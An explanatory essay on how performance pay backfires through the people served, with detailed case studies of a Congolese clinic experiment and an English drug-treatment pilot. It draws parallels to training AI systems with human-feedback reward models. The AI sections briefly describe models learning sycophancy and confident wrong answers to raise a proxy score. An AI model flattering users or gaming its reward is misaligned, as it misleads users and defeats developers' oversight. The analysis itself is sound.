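# How performance pay can backfire through the people served, and what this means for rewarding AI systems

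## Performance pay, measures and the people served

Under performance pay, someone earns more when a measured result goes up. Governments and aid donors use it for clinics, schools and treatment services, and firms use it for their staff. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do something similar when they train a system to raise a score. The measured result often depends on someone outside the arrangement, such as a patient who comes to the clinic, a client who stays in treatment or a user who clicks. These people have their own beliefs and habits, and a reward designed without considering them can backfire. In an experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo, clinics that earned money per patient drew fewer patients than clinics without that reward.

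Suppose a health ministry pays a rural clinic a fee for every visit. The ministry is the payer, which chooses what to count and pays by the count. The clinic is the provider, which earns the reward. The patient is the recipient, meaning the person served, not whoever receives the money. The number of visits is the measure, or proxy. In health policy, paying health facilities for the services they deliver or the quality they reach is called performance-based financing.

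The ministry rewards visits, but its target is the villagers' health. Visits and health usually rise together, because sick people who see a nurse tend to do better than those who do not, but either can rise without the other. A nurse who spreads one consultation over two days doubles the number of visits without making the patient healthier. A clinic that persuades villagers to sleep under bed nets may improve their health but see fewer malaria patients, and so earn less. A reward backfires when it leaves things worse than they would have been without it, and it matters whether that means fewer visits, worse health or both.

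Miller and Babiarz (2013), in *Pay-for-Performance Incentives in Low- and Middle-Income Country Health Programs*, knew of only two schemes that paid for health directly. One reason is that health is expensive to measure, since somebody has to draw blood or weigh the child. Another is that providers control only part of it. Whether a newborn survives depends heavily on what the mother did during pregnancy, and a midwife who doubts that she can change this may ignore a bonus for survival. Most payers therefore reward services, which providers can influence more but still don't fully control, because patients have to come for them.

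### The ordinary argument for performance pay

In poorer countries, the argument for performance pay usually begins with staff effort. Miller and Babiarz cite studies that found up to 75 percent of health workers absent from their posts, and others in which staff who were present gave worse care than they knew how to give. More training would not solve these problems, but a fee for each visit gives a clinic a reason to open and to give care good enough to attract patients.

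The argument also rests on local knowledge. Staff know, or can ask, why villagers stay away, but a ministry in the capital cannot easily find out. The opening hours might clash with market day, or the charge might be slightly too high. A detailed rulebook would probably miss such things, whereas a reward for results leaves staff free to act on them. In one of the two schemes that paid for health, researchers offered primary school principals in rural China money for reducing anaemia among their pupils. The principals gave out supplements at school and also persuaded parents to serve more iron-rich food at home, and anaemia fell by roughly a quarter. In Nicaragua, health facility managers who were offered a bonus for check-ups got schoolteachers, community organisers and the local media to help bring mothers in.

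Finally, the recipients respond. When the clinic lowers its charge, opens earlier, treats people with more care and advertises these changes, villagers for whom the trip was not quite worth it start coming for treatment. The ministry ends up with more visits and healthier villagers.

This final step assumes that the villager is a simple utility maximiser, a person with fixed, consistent preferences and accurate beliefs, whose choices therefore show what is good for them. Such a person would not stay away because a visit had become cheaper or better, and would not keep coming for something that did them harm. The scheme can fail at this step even if the staff work as hard and understand the village as well as the ministry hoped.

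The argument also has an internal tension. Economists commonly say that bad clinics survive because patients cannot observe a provider's effort or judge the quality of care, and so cannot punish a poor provider by going elsewhere. Miller and Babiarz give this as a reason why poor effort persists even in private practice, where competition might be expected to end it. But patients who cannot tell bad care from good may not notice when care improves, in which case better care alone will not bring them in.

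### Where real people differ

People differ from the simple utility maximiser in at least five ways that matter for performance pay. First, they infer quality from price and promotion, so a half-price banner and a man waving menus at the door can make a passer-by wonder what is wrong with the food. Second, they care about a helper's motives, so a salesman's praise for a mattress counts for less once the customer learns he is on commission.

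People also choose against their later interest, for example by starting another episode at midnight before an early train. Sometimes the service changes what they want. A child who gets sweetened yoghurt at nursery every day may come to refuse the plain kind. People also misjudge the quality of what they get. A patient with a cold may be delighted with a prescription for antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus. Miller and Babiarz mention a similar medical practice, giving patients a glucose drip that they do not need but that looks like serious treatment.

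Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Someone who knows little about clinics and treats an unusually low price as a warning may be making good use of the only evidence they have. But the payer also needs to consider how the behaviour affects the scheme. Distrust of a low price or of a paid helper can keep people away, and the measure may then fall. Weak self-control, altered wants and misjudged quality are more dangerous because they allow the measure to rise while the target falls, which makes the scheme look successful in the payer's figures.

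A recipient response is any change in what recipients do, believe or want that the reward causes, either directly or through what the provider does to earn it. The term covers more than the five departures. For example, Miller and Babiarz raise the possibility that if a school improves its lunches to earn a nutrition bonus, parents may serve cheaper suppers. Those parents may have consistent preferences and accurate beliefs. They are spending the family's money where it now does the most good, but the cheaper suppers still offset part of the school's improvement.

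### Failures on the provider's side

Most criticism of performance pay concerns what providers do. In the crudest failure, they misreport their results. Weisbrod (2025), in *Why Strong Rewards in Government and Nonprofit Programs Don’t Work*, describes police patrols in at least one large American city that falsified their performance reports, and warns against any scheme in which providers report their own results. Audits help with this, but they cost money.

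A provider that reports honestly can still increase its bonuses by choosing its clients. If a clinic earns a bonus for each patient who recovers, the sickest patients and those in the remotest villages are less profitable, so the clinic has a reason to leave them to other providers. Some payers offset this by paying more for services in difficult areas. Miller and Babiarz think such adjustments can reduce the selection of easy cases, but that eliminating it is nearly impossible.

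*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of how performance pay affects the work it doesn't reward. Its leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the paper's model, a worker's tasks all draw on one supply of attention, so a stronger reward for one task pulls attention away from the rest. A payer should therefore reward a task less strongly the harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete with it. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage, even though one task can be measured well and workers respond eagerly to money. The paper also considers dividing the work so that one teacher takes the basic skills and another the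 higher-order ones. The payer can then reward the first teacher strongly without drawing attention away from the higher-order skills.

The evidence for this kind of neglect is mixed. Miller and Babiarz report that a school meal programme in Kenya, which rewarded better nutrition, cut teaching time by 15 percent, and that the Chinese anaemia bonus may have lowered test scores in some cases. They also list several rigorous studies that found no clear sign of harm to unrewarded work. Providers do seem to favour the work that earns bonuses most easily. A programme in Rwanda paid clinics $4.59 for each additional delivery in a health facility and $0.09 for each woman who completed her quarterly prenatal visits. Deliveries in facilities rose a good deal, but the share of women who completed all their visits did not rise.

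The Rwandan result also shows how hard it can be to separate provider behavior from recipient responses. The tiny fee gave clinics little reason to encourage prenatal visits, but local beliefs also discouraged women from acknowledging a pregnancy early, and honest bookkeeping would not have changed that. A useful check is to imagine a provider that counts truthfully, takes every client and neglects nothing. Patients who distrust a cheap clinic would still stay home, and patients who want unnecessary antibiotics would still ask for them. Audits and better job design therefore do much less against recipient responses than against gaming by providers.

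### Goodhart's law

The usual name for trouble between measures and targets is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people use it as a goal. It comes from a 1975 paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give his original wording, according to which a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version came later. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number that people try to hit, and not the health or learning behind it.)

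The popular version of Goodhart's law claims more than Goodhart did. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that he was making a technical remark about statistical regularities, not advising against targets. The social scientist Donald Campbell, who seems to have had the idea first, described a problem closer to those of clinics and schools. He held that when a number is used heavily in social decisions, people are tempted to corrupt it, and it then distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

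Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that are often grouped together as Goodhart's law. First, any imperfect measure partly reflects luck, so choosing the highest scorers means choosing partly for luck. Second, a link between the measure and the goal that held in the ordinary range may fail at extremes nobody had observed. Third, an intervention can itself break the link. Fourth, other people with their own aims may exploit the measure. Manheim's later paper illustrates the third mechanism with a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, starts giving marks for questions, and gets a stream of questions that hold up the lesson.

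Recipients' responses can set off several of these mechanisms, but Goodhart's law does not cover all their effects, because it concerns only the link between a measure and its target. If a per-visit fee leads a clinic to do things that put patients off, visits fall, and health may fall too. The number of visits may still be an excellent guide to health, even though the payer is getting less of what it paid for.

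### How an AI system gets its score

The counterpart of performance pay for an AI system is reinforcement learning. The system tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent and low-scoring behaviour rarer. The system does not need to want a reward for this to work. After many rounds, it behaves in whatever way scored well, whether or not anyone intended that behaviour.

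Games come with a score, but a chat assistant has to give good answers to open questions, so its developers have to get the score from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. First, developers train a language model, a program that produces text, until it can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing a person two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They use many such choices to train another program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer and express the prediction as a number. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well.

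Developers use a reward model largely to save money. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, good preference data are slow and costly to collect on a large scale, and training needs far more scores than people could supply by hand. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a refinement in which developers occasionally collect fresh comparisons from people and use them to update the reward model. Developers can also use the reactions of ordinary users. In its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals it has used. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

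In the terms of the clinic example, the developer is the payer, the AI system is the provider, the user is the recipient, and the score is the measure. The target is whatever the developer wants for users, such as accurate answers or useful help. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can push it too far. Unlike in the clinic, the people whose choices shaped the reward model may be hired raters rather than the users the assistant later serves. The measure then records the raters' reactions, including their errors. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, an accurate reward model will predict that preference, and training will make confident wrong answers more common.

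For some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, developers can check the result automatically and reward the system for being right. Lambert describes this as the newest kind of training used after the initial stage, and says it works where results are verifiable. Flattering users cannot raise the score on these tasks, as it can when the only test of an answer is whether somebody liked it.

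## Congolese clinics paid per patient that drew fewer patients

Between 2010 and 2012, the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo tried performance pay for clinics in Haut-Katanga, a district of about 1.26 million people in the south-east of the country. The usual argument for such pay is that clinic staff know why villagers stay away, and a reward gives them a reason to act on what they know. *Money for Nothing?* (Huillery and Seban, 2017) compared clinics that earned government money by the number of patients with clinics that received a fixed sum. Staff at the clinics paid per patient put in more effort, but fewer of the people living nearby used a clinic.

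Health care in the district had much room for improvement. In a 2009 survey, 29 percent of recent births had taken place outside a health facility, and 24 percent of mothers had received no prenatal care in their last pregnancy. Only a fifth of facilities had running water, and a third had no examining table. A health worker saw about seven patients a day, so staff had time for more. A visit for an illness cost the patient $0.58 on average, and medicines usually cost more than the visit.

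### A fixed budget and a floating price

A random draw split the district's 96 health areas, which had 152 facilities, into two groups. The government paid facilities in one group according to the grade and experience of their staff, and facilities in the other by the volume of certain services. For ordinary clinics, these were first visits for an illness, prenatal visits, deliveries, referrals of pregnant women to a larger centre, full childhood vaccination, tetanus vaccination and family planning. Larger centres could also earn money for caesareans, blood transfusions and referrals to hospital. The listed prices included $0.60 for a first visit for an illness, $1.20 for a prenatal visit and $5 for a delivery. Both groups had the same training, supervision and supplies of medicine.

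Huillery and Seban write the payment to facility *i* in month *m* as

P(i,m) = α(i) + β(m) × Q(i,m)

where α is a fixed amount, Q is the quantity of each listed service and β is its price. For the fixed-payment clinics β was zero, and for the clinics paid per patient α was zero. The government also wanted to spend the same on both groups, so that any difference between them would come from the reward and not from extra money. It therefore adjusted the prices every month:

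β(m) = average fixed payment ÷ average quantity of services in the per-patient group

The clinics were competing for shares of a fixed pot, and the price list set only how much each service was worth relative to the others. Suppose that visits were the only listed service and that the average clinic had 500 a month. The average payment was about $550 a month, so a clinic would earn $1.10 per visit. A clinic that doubled its visits while the others did not change theirs would get nearly twice as much money. If every clinic doubled its visits, the price per visit would halve and each clinic would get the same amount as before. If visits fell everywhere, the price would rise and the average clinic would still get $550. Any income the clinics lost as a group therefore had to come from a drop in what patients paid.

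The Haut-Katanga scheme was an unusually pure form of performance pay, because the government's whole payment to the per-patient clinics depended on volume. *What Happens When Donors Pull Out?*, a study of health workers' motivation, describes another Congolese scheme in which staff received a monthly supplement of $75 regardless of their facility's score and $25 more if it reached a certain level. In Haut-Katanga, government payments made up about half of a typical clinic's revenue, and patients' fees made up the rest. The fixed-payment clinics therefore also had a reason to attract patients, so the experiment compares a strong reward for volume with a weaker one.

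The clinics reported their own numbers, so they had an opportunity to cheat. Officials compared the monthly reports with the clinics' registers, and independent associations were supposed to look for 30 of the listed patients in their homes. Each clinic had only about three of these home checks during the whole experiment, and a clinic that failed one lost only the payment for the missing patients. Even so, the share of listed patients the checkers could not find was only slightly higher at per-patient clinics (21 percent) than at fixed-payment clinics (17 percent), and the difference could be due to chance. Some of the missing people had moved or were out that day.

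The registers were also unreliable because staff at the fixed-payment clinics, who earned nothing from the government by recording a visit, filled in fewer consultation reports. Comparing the registers would have made the per-patient clinics look better than they were, so the researchers instead asked people at home whether they had been to a clinic. Bredenkamp's World Bank paper on the pilot, *Dealing with Difficult Design Decisions*, lists household behaviour among the things the pilot was meant to study. The final survey reached 1,708 households in 87 of the 96 areas. Heavy rain and an insurgency kept the interviewers out of the other nine.

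### More effort and fewer visits

The table gives the main results from Huillery and Seban. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the payment rule made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| | Fixed payment | Paid per patient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff present at unannounced visits during the scheme | 58% | 65% | 0.067 |
| Outreach trips for listed services, per worker per year | 10 | 16 | 0.096 |
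| Fee for the last prenatal visit, as reported by women (Congolese francs) | 583 | 458 | 0.019 |
| People who visited a facility in the past 12 months | 50% | 44% | 0.001 |
| Recently pregnant women who used prenatal care | 79% | 69% | 0.004 |
| Weight-for-age of children aged 0 to 5 (standard deviations from the reference) | −1.09 | −1.25 | 0.066 |
| Average monthly pay per worker, as reported by facility heads (francs) | 56,168 | 36,915 | 0.079 |
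| Staff present after the scheme ended | 57% | 45% | 0.099 |

The fall in clinic use is the firmest finding. It was concentrated in prenatal care and in visits for illness. The per-patient areas were not simply healthier, because even among people who said they had been ill, 57 percent went to a clinic there, against 62 percent in the fixed-payment areas. Vaccination, deliveries, postnatal care and family planning showed no clear change. (The 2017 abstract mentions a fall in postnatal care, but the paper's tables place it in prenatal care.)

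The evidence of extra effort is weaker, though most of it points the same way, and some accounts have inflated it. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Impact of Fee-for-Service Schemes on Health Service Utilization*, reports that attendance rose by 14 percentage points. The actual rise was seven points, so the summary seems to confuse points with percent. The paper's text reports a 43 percent rise in preventive sessions at the clinic, such as vaccination days, for listed services, but its table implies a rise of about 30 percent, with a p-value just above 0.1.

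The scheme looks like a success if judged only by staff effort, as it was in a report by the Navarra Center for International Development on a talk Huillery gave there. NCID (2015) listed the gains in staff attendance, outreach and preventive sessions, along with the low rate of invented patients, and concluded that the findings generally supported this way of funding clinics. It did not mention how many people came to the clinics.

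The effect on health, the government's target, is less certain. Children in the per-patient areas were 0.16 standard deviations lighter for their age, but their height, survival and household deaths did not clearly differ. Huillery and Seban suggest that the missed prenatal visits may explain the lower weights. That can be only part of the explanation, because the comparison included children up to the age of five, and the older ones were born before the scheme began in June 2010. Among children born before the payments stopped, the gap was slightly smaller (p = 0.18).

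The survey's timing is another complication, because some of the missing visits may date from after the scheme ended. Interviewers arrived about four months after the government had stopped paying both groups of clinics, and they asked about the past 12 months. In those last few months, staff attendance at the former per-patient clinics was well below that at the others, so patients were more likely to find nobody there. This cannot be the main explanation for the gap in prenatal care. Among women who gave birth before September 2012, when the payments ended, 86 percent had used prenatal care in the per-patient areas and 94 percent in the others. The survey doesn't allow a similar check for visits due to illness.

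The draw also left the groups slightly uneven. In the fixed-payment group, 23 percent of clinics were in towns, compared with 12 percent in the per-patient group, and people in towns may use clinics differently. The researchers adjusted for this, and before the scheme almost the same share of mothers had used prenatal care in both groups. An unlucky draw therefore probably does not explain a gap of ten percentage points.

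### How the clinics lost half their fee income

Staff at the per-patient clinics tried to attract patients partly by limiting fee increases. Fees had risen a good deal across the district since 2009, but less at these clinics. By the end, their patients paid 26 percent less for an illness visit than patients elsewhere. For medicines, the paper's text gives a difference of 49 percent, but its table implies 44.

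Lower prices and fewer patients can account for most of the gap in patient revenue between the per-patient and fixed-payment clinics. The share of people who used a clinic was 12 percent lower under per-patient payment. If each patient also paid 49 percent less, the per-patient clinics would collect roughly 0.88 × 0.51, or 45 percent, of what the fixed-payment clinics collected. Using the table's figure for medicines instead gives 49 percent. The per-patient clinics actually took in about 274,000 francs a month from patients, which is also 49 percent of the 563,000 at the fixed-payment clinics. The match is partly luck, because consultation fees differed by less than medicine prices did.

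For prenatal visits, charging less was a reasonable risk. Women in the per-patient areas paid about 14 US cents less per visit. At the listed price of $1.20, a clinic's income per visit fell from $1.84 to $1.70, so it needed only 8 percent more visits to break even. For medicines, patients paid about $1.74 less each, almost three times the $0.60 that the government listed for a new illness. Even if lower charges had attracted patients as the staff hoped, the clinics would have needed a very large increase to make up the difference.

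The mistake reduced staff pay, since wages came out of the clinic's revenue. Average pay was about a third lower than in the other group according to facility heads, and 28 percent lower according to the workers' own answers. Once fees were low, staff were afraid to raise them. In interviews held while the scheme was running, workers at per-patient clinics said people would complain and demand might fall even further.

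### Did low fees look like poor care?

Huillery and Seban suggest that villagers may have read the low fees and extra promotion as signs of poor quality. *Misplaced Effort* (2016), an earlier version of their paper, says the combination may have come across as aggressive marketing. J-PAL also gives the price signal as the reason use fell despite lower fees.

One pattern in the results fits this explanation. Fees were clearly lower for prenatal visits and for illness, the same services that people used less. For deliveries, vaccinations and postnatal visits, neither fees nor use differed clearly. However, low use could also have led to the lower fees. A clinic that is short of patients has a reason to keep its fees down, and some staff said they were doing this.

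The interviewers also asked people who had not used a service for their main reason. Among recently pregnant women, 8 percent in the per-patient areas had stayed away because the clinic was too far, compared with 3 percent in the fixed-payment areas. Another 9 percent in the per-patient areas saw little use in prenatal care or did not know what it was, compared with 6 percent in the fixed-payment areas. Together these differences account for eight of the ten percentage points by which prenatal care was lower in the per-patient areas. Clinics were equally far away in both groups, so Huillery and Seban interpret the complaints about distance as a sign that women in the per-patient areas thought the visit was less worth the walk.

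That is a reasonable reading, but it does not explain why women thought so. Only 1 percent said the care was poor, compared with none in the fixed-payment areas. A woman who suspects bad care might also say the visit is of little interest to her, but if a low fee had made many women suspicious, more of them would probably have mentioned quality.

The answers about illness fit the price explanation even less well. Of the people who had been ill in the fixed-payment areas, 38 percent did not go to a clinic, and 16 percent stayed away because it was too expensive. In the per-patient areas, where fees were lower, the share who gave cost as the reason was about three points higher. That difference may be chance (p = 0.14), but it makes up more than half of the fall in visits among sick people. The answers also don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that very few people found the services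 too expensive. They need some caution, though, because *Misplaced Effort* says the researchers failed to ask why people did not use care for illness, yet the 2017 version reports answers from 5,920 people.

It is also unclear what signal the villagers could have seen. Fees in their own area had gone up, though by less than elsewhere. To notice that their clinic was cheap, they would have had to compare it with one in another health area, and the nearest was almost 16 kilometres away on average. Promotion also rose only modestly. The average worker made six more outreach trips a year, and about half of the workers in each group made none.

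### Cheaper bednets brought more takers

Trials of other health goods have found that lower prices bring more people in. In the best known, published in 2010, Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas randomly varied the price of insecticide-treated bednets at prenatal clinics in Kenya. The share of pregnant women who took a net fell by 60 percentage points when the price rose from zero to $0.60. Women who got a free net were no less likely to use it than women who had paid. If a price of zero had made the nets look worthless, many of these women would have refused them or left them unused.

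In another Kenyan trial, which Dupas published in 2014, households received vouchers for bednets at different prices, and again more households bought nets when the price was lower. This result seems to contradict Huillery and Seban's explanation, but they point out that each voucher showed the net's market value as well as the subsidised price. Households could see that they were being offered a valuable net cheaply, while villagers in Haut-Katanga could not see that a cheap consultation was valuable.

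Buyers can inspect a bednet, while the value of a check-up depends on the skill and care of whoever performs it. Cohen and Dupas also offered their nets to women who had already come to a clinic, whereas the Congolese villagers had to decide whether to make the trip. A low price might well make people more suspicious of care than of nets. But a lower fee also makes a visit easier to afford, so fewer people would come only if their suspicion outweighed that advantage. Huillery and Seban's evidence that people treat price as a sign of quality includes an experiment from the *Journal of Wine Economics*, which may not apply to rural clinics.

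### Worn equipment and altered motives

Villagers may have had more direct evidence of poor quality than the price. When interviewers inspected the clinics at the end, those paid per patient more often lacked a sink, clean towels, sterilising equipment or an examining table, and they had fewer microscopes and fridges and less fuel. A clinic with half the fee income will find it harder to replace such things, and patients who notice may stay away and tell their neighbours. In this account, low fees still reduce attendance, but by leaving the clinic short of money rather than by leading villagers to infer poor quality from the price.

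The surveys don't settle this either. Patients leaving the per-patient clinics were as satisfied as patients elsewhere, and hardly any complained about the equipment, but their answers leave out people who had been put off from coming. The researchers inspected the equipment only after the scheme had ended, when low revenue could have been a result of lost patients as well as a cause. The clinics may also have differed in equipment from the start. In 2009, 67 percent of the future fixed-payment clinics had an examining table, against about 55 percent of the others, although that difference could be chance.

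A larger budget might have prevented the decline. The government spent $0.43 per resident a year in both groups, while similar schemes in other countries have spent $2 to $3. With more money, a clinic could have charged patients less and still bought supplies such as towels.

The staff's motives may have changed too. Economists and psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, such as pay, from intrinsic motivation, which comes from the work itself. The World Bank's *What makes health workers get up in the morning* gives the example of an intrinsically motivated person who works long hours for the pleasure of finishing the job and would do so without overtime pay. The common worry about performance pay is that it crowds out intrinsic motivation, so that people who once worked because they cared about patients come to work for the money.

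Some of the answers from Haut-Katanga suggest this. When asked for the main advantage and the main disadvantage of their job, 50 percent of workers at the per-patient clinics mentioned money or material comfort, compared with 38 percent at the fixed-payment clinics. The difference was larger for money as an advantage than as a disadvantage, which would be surprising if the workers were just complaining about their lower pay. The heads of the per-patient clinics also rated their satisfaction about one point lower on a ten-point scale. Patients may have trusted the staff less if they sensed such a change, but those who came were about as pleased with their welcome as patients at the other clinics, and their consultations were no shorter.

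The most striking evidence about motivation is staff attendance after the scheme ended. The government stopped paying both groups at the same time, leaving patients' fees as the main reward for attracting visits in both. If performance pay had no lasting effect, attendance should have been about the same in the two groups. Instead, it fell from 65 to 45 percent at the per-patient clinics but only from 58 to 57 percent at the fixed-payment clinics.

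Some of that drop may come from lost enthusiasm, and some from lower pay. The per-patient clinics were still charging less, so each visit now brought in less money than at the other clinics, and wages were lower. A worker who cared only about pay would have had less reason to turn up. Huillery and Seban mention both causes and do not claim to separate them. Either way, a payer who offers a temporary reward risks leaving the service worse off once it ends.

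### What the staff did not know

Perhaps the staff misjudged what kept people away. They worked on fees, on opportunities to visit and on telling people when sessions took place. The survey suggests that many non-users did not see why they needed the service, so telling them the session times was of little use. Huillery and Seban found it surprising that the clinics did not try to explain the benefits of care. Nobody had trained the staff to increase demand, and the payments came with no advice on it.

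They also wonder whether the reward made it harder for staff to think of a better approach. In several laboratory experiments, people with a large reward at stake did worse at difficult tasks, perhaps because stress or a narrow focus made them less inventive. Half of the Congolese clinics' revenue was at stake. But the experiment did not directly measure how inventively the staff thought, so this explanation is a guess.

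If staff didn't know what patients wanted, that could explain why their efforts failed to attract more patients, but it explains less well why fewer came. If lower fees and extra outreach had simply had no effect, clinic use should have been about the same in both groups. Because it fell, something the staff did must have put people off or damaged the clinics. Lack of knowledge could still explain why staff chose that strategy, while the low prices, the worn equipment or the change in motives could explain why it backfired.

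The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because it randomized how the government paid clinics, and the fees, promotion, equipment and staff's motives all changed afterwards. The payment rule also changed who got the money. *Misplaced Effort* reports that 93 percent of workers at the per-patient clinics received a share of the government payment, against 77 percent at the others, mainly because cleaners, receptionists and other non-medical staff were more likely to be included. To isolate the price signal, researchers would have to set fees at random and make up the lost revenue, so that low fees did not also leave clinics run-down. Some of the cheap clinics could then display the full cost of a visit, as the bednet vouchers displayed the market value. If people stayed away only from the cheap clinics that did not display it, suspicion of low prices would be the likely cause.

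### From "non-standard" demand to a slight decrease

Researchers have interpreted this experiment in several ways over the years. In the earliest version of the paper, *Performance-Based Financing, Motivation and Final Output in the Health Sector*, Huillery and Seban (2014) blamed a lack of capacity among the staff and also reported a shift from intrinsic to extrinsic motivation. In the abstract, they mentioned lost revenue but not fewer patients.

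A year later, *Financial Incentives are Counterproductive in Non-Profit Sectors* (Huillery and Seban, 2015) attributed the scheme's failure to how villagers responded instead. It said the scheme failed "because demand is non-standard", meaning that people used less care even though it had become cheaper and easier to reach. Huillery and Seban concluded that management tools from business were inappropriate in sectors such as health.

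The 2016 version attributed the problem to misplaced effort by the staff, and its abstract said that a loss of motivation did not seem to play a role. The 2017 version kept that explanation but again included a change in motives. *Financial Incentives, Efforts, and Performances in the Health Sector*, the published article (Huillery and Seban, 2021), reports that payment by volume "slightly decreased service utilization" and that intrinsic motivation fell. Its abstract no longer mentions children's health.

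The published wording better reflects the strength of the evidence. It leaves out the uncertain finding on children's weight and gives no definite reason why villagers stayed away. "Slightly" may understate the drop in prenatal care, where about one in eight of the women who would otherwise have gone did not go. But it fits the results overall, since most of the listed services did not clearly change.

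The 2015 and 2017 readings are also more similar than they sound. If villagers had been simple utility maximisers, lower fees and more outreach would have brought in at least a few more of them, and the staff's strategy would not have been misplaced. The staff misjudged how these particular people would respond. The experiment does not justify the 2015 conclusion about health care in general, since the Rwandan scheme also paid clinics by volume and did raise deliveries in facilities. *Impacts of performance-based financing on health system performance* (Shapira, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues, 2023) compared a later Congolese programme with unconditional funding and found that it improved most of the areas examined. That programme paid for quality as well as volume and left patients' fees unchanged.

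## English drug services paid for recovery whose clients completed treatment less often

In England, the government tried paying drug treatment services for results much closer to its goal of client recovery than the visits that clinics in Haut-Katanga were paid for. From April 2012 to March 2014, eight areas tied some or all of their services' income to results such as clients finishing treatment free of the drug they depended on. As in Haut-Katanga, the measure that earned payment fell. The share of new drug clients in these areas who completed treatment within a year dropped from 34 percent before the pilot to 24 percent during it, while the share in the rest of England rose slightly.

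### What the areas paid for, and when

The pilot followed a new drug strategy in 2010 that aimed to get people off drugs for good. The government thought earlier policy had focused on getting people into treatment and keeping them there, which for many heroin users meant a long-term prescription for a substitute such as methadone. An official in one pilot area complained of people "retiring on methadone scripts". To test whether paying for recovery would help, the Department of Health chose eight of the 29 areas that volunteered.

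Local authorities paid the services. Every area had to reward progress towards abstinence, reduced offending, and better health and wellbeing (Jones, Pierce and colleagues, 2018, *Does paying service providers by results improve recovery outcomes for drug misusers*). Each area could decide how much of the contract's value depended on these results. Three chose all of it, four chose between 20 and 30 percent, and one chose 10 percent.

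The full-risk contracts were less severe than their name suggests. The official final report, *Evaluation of the Drugs and Alcohol Recovery Payment by Results Pilot Programme* (Donmall, Sutton and colleagues, 2017), describes one contract in which nearly half the income depended on 22 local indicators, most of them about the service's own work. Another contract paid 30 percent of the price as soon as the service took on a client.

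The remaining payments depended on results that could only be observed later. A service could show at a review during treatment that a client had stopped using drugs, and at discharge that the client had completed treatment. It had to wait another twelve months to show that the client had stayed away. For a client who started in June and finished in December, the last payment depended on what happened up to the following December. Some areas paid in advance and reclaimed the money if the result did not follow, because small charities could not wait that long.

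The largest payments were usually for clients completing treatment and for their not returning afterwards. A client who never completed treatment earned the service neither payment. Services also had little to gain beyond their old budgets. One manager said a provider could only "lose or come out even".

### Fewer clients completed treatment

The first study of the pilot, *The impact of paying treatment providers for outcomes* (2015), by Thomas Mason and colleagues, compared the year before the scheme with its first year. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in other areas from the change in the pilot areas and assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the scheme. Relative to other areas, the chance of completing treatment fell by 1.3 percentage points, and the chance that a client declined to continue rose by 0.9 points.

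Out of every thousand clients under the scheme, about 87 completed treatment and about 14 declined to continue. The study's odds ratios imply that, without the scheme, about 100 would have completed treatment and about 5 would have declined to continue. The increase in refusals is small, but it is the most direct measure of clients turning down the service.

Jones and colleagues later examined 303,116 spells of treatment over four years, two before the scheme and two during it. They followed new clients for twelve months, so their completion rates are much higher than in the first study. The table shows what had happened to new clients a year after they started, based on counts in the final report. An unplanned exit means the client left without an agreed discharge.

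| Status after 12 months | Pilot areas, before | Pilot areas, during | Rest of England, before | Rest of England, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug clients: completed | 34% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| Drug clients: unplanned exit | 39% | 47% | 41% | 41% |
| Drug clients: still in treatment | 27% | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| Alcohol clients: completed | 48% | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| Alcohol clients: unplanned exit | 45% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
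| Alcohol clients: still in treatment | 7% | 12% | 10% | 11% |

If the pilot areas had followed the national trend, about 354 of every thousand new drug clients would have completed treatment, but only 245 did. Part of this gap may be due to harder cases, since the share of clients using opiates rose in the pilot areas and fell elsewhere. The two evaluations adjusted for such differences in slightly different ways. Their estimates imply that the scheme reduced completions by about 70 to 110 per thousand new clients, a large effect even at the lower end.

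Access to treatment also worsened for drug clients. Among those who started treatment, the share who had waited more than three weeks rose from 4.2 percent before the scheme to 7.2 percent during it. The share of assessed people who never started treatment rose from 2 to 8 percent, but the whole increase came from one area, which may have also assessed people for less intensive help.

### Better results for those still in treatment

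Some results improved. The share of clients who reported at a review that they were using no illicit drugs or alcohol rose from 22 to 27 percent in the pilot areas and fell from 23 to 22 percent elsewhere. The trend in injecting also looked better in the pilot areas than elsewhere, although the pilot areas' rate hardly changed, going from about 15 percent of clients at review before the scheme to about 16 percent during it. The rate elsewhere rose from 13 to 14 percent.

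These figures cover only people who stayed long enough to have a review. If the scheme drove away clients who were still using drugs, the remaining group would look more abstinent even if nobody had changed. The figures also rely on what clients told staff, and some clients had a reason to hide their drug use. One man on methadone told interviewers that he was also using other drugs but didn't ask for a higher dose because he feared the service would stop his prescription.

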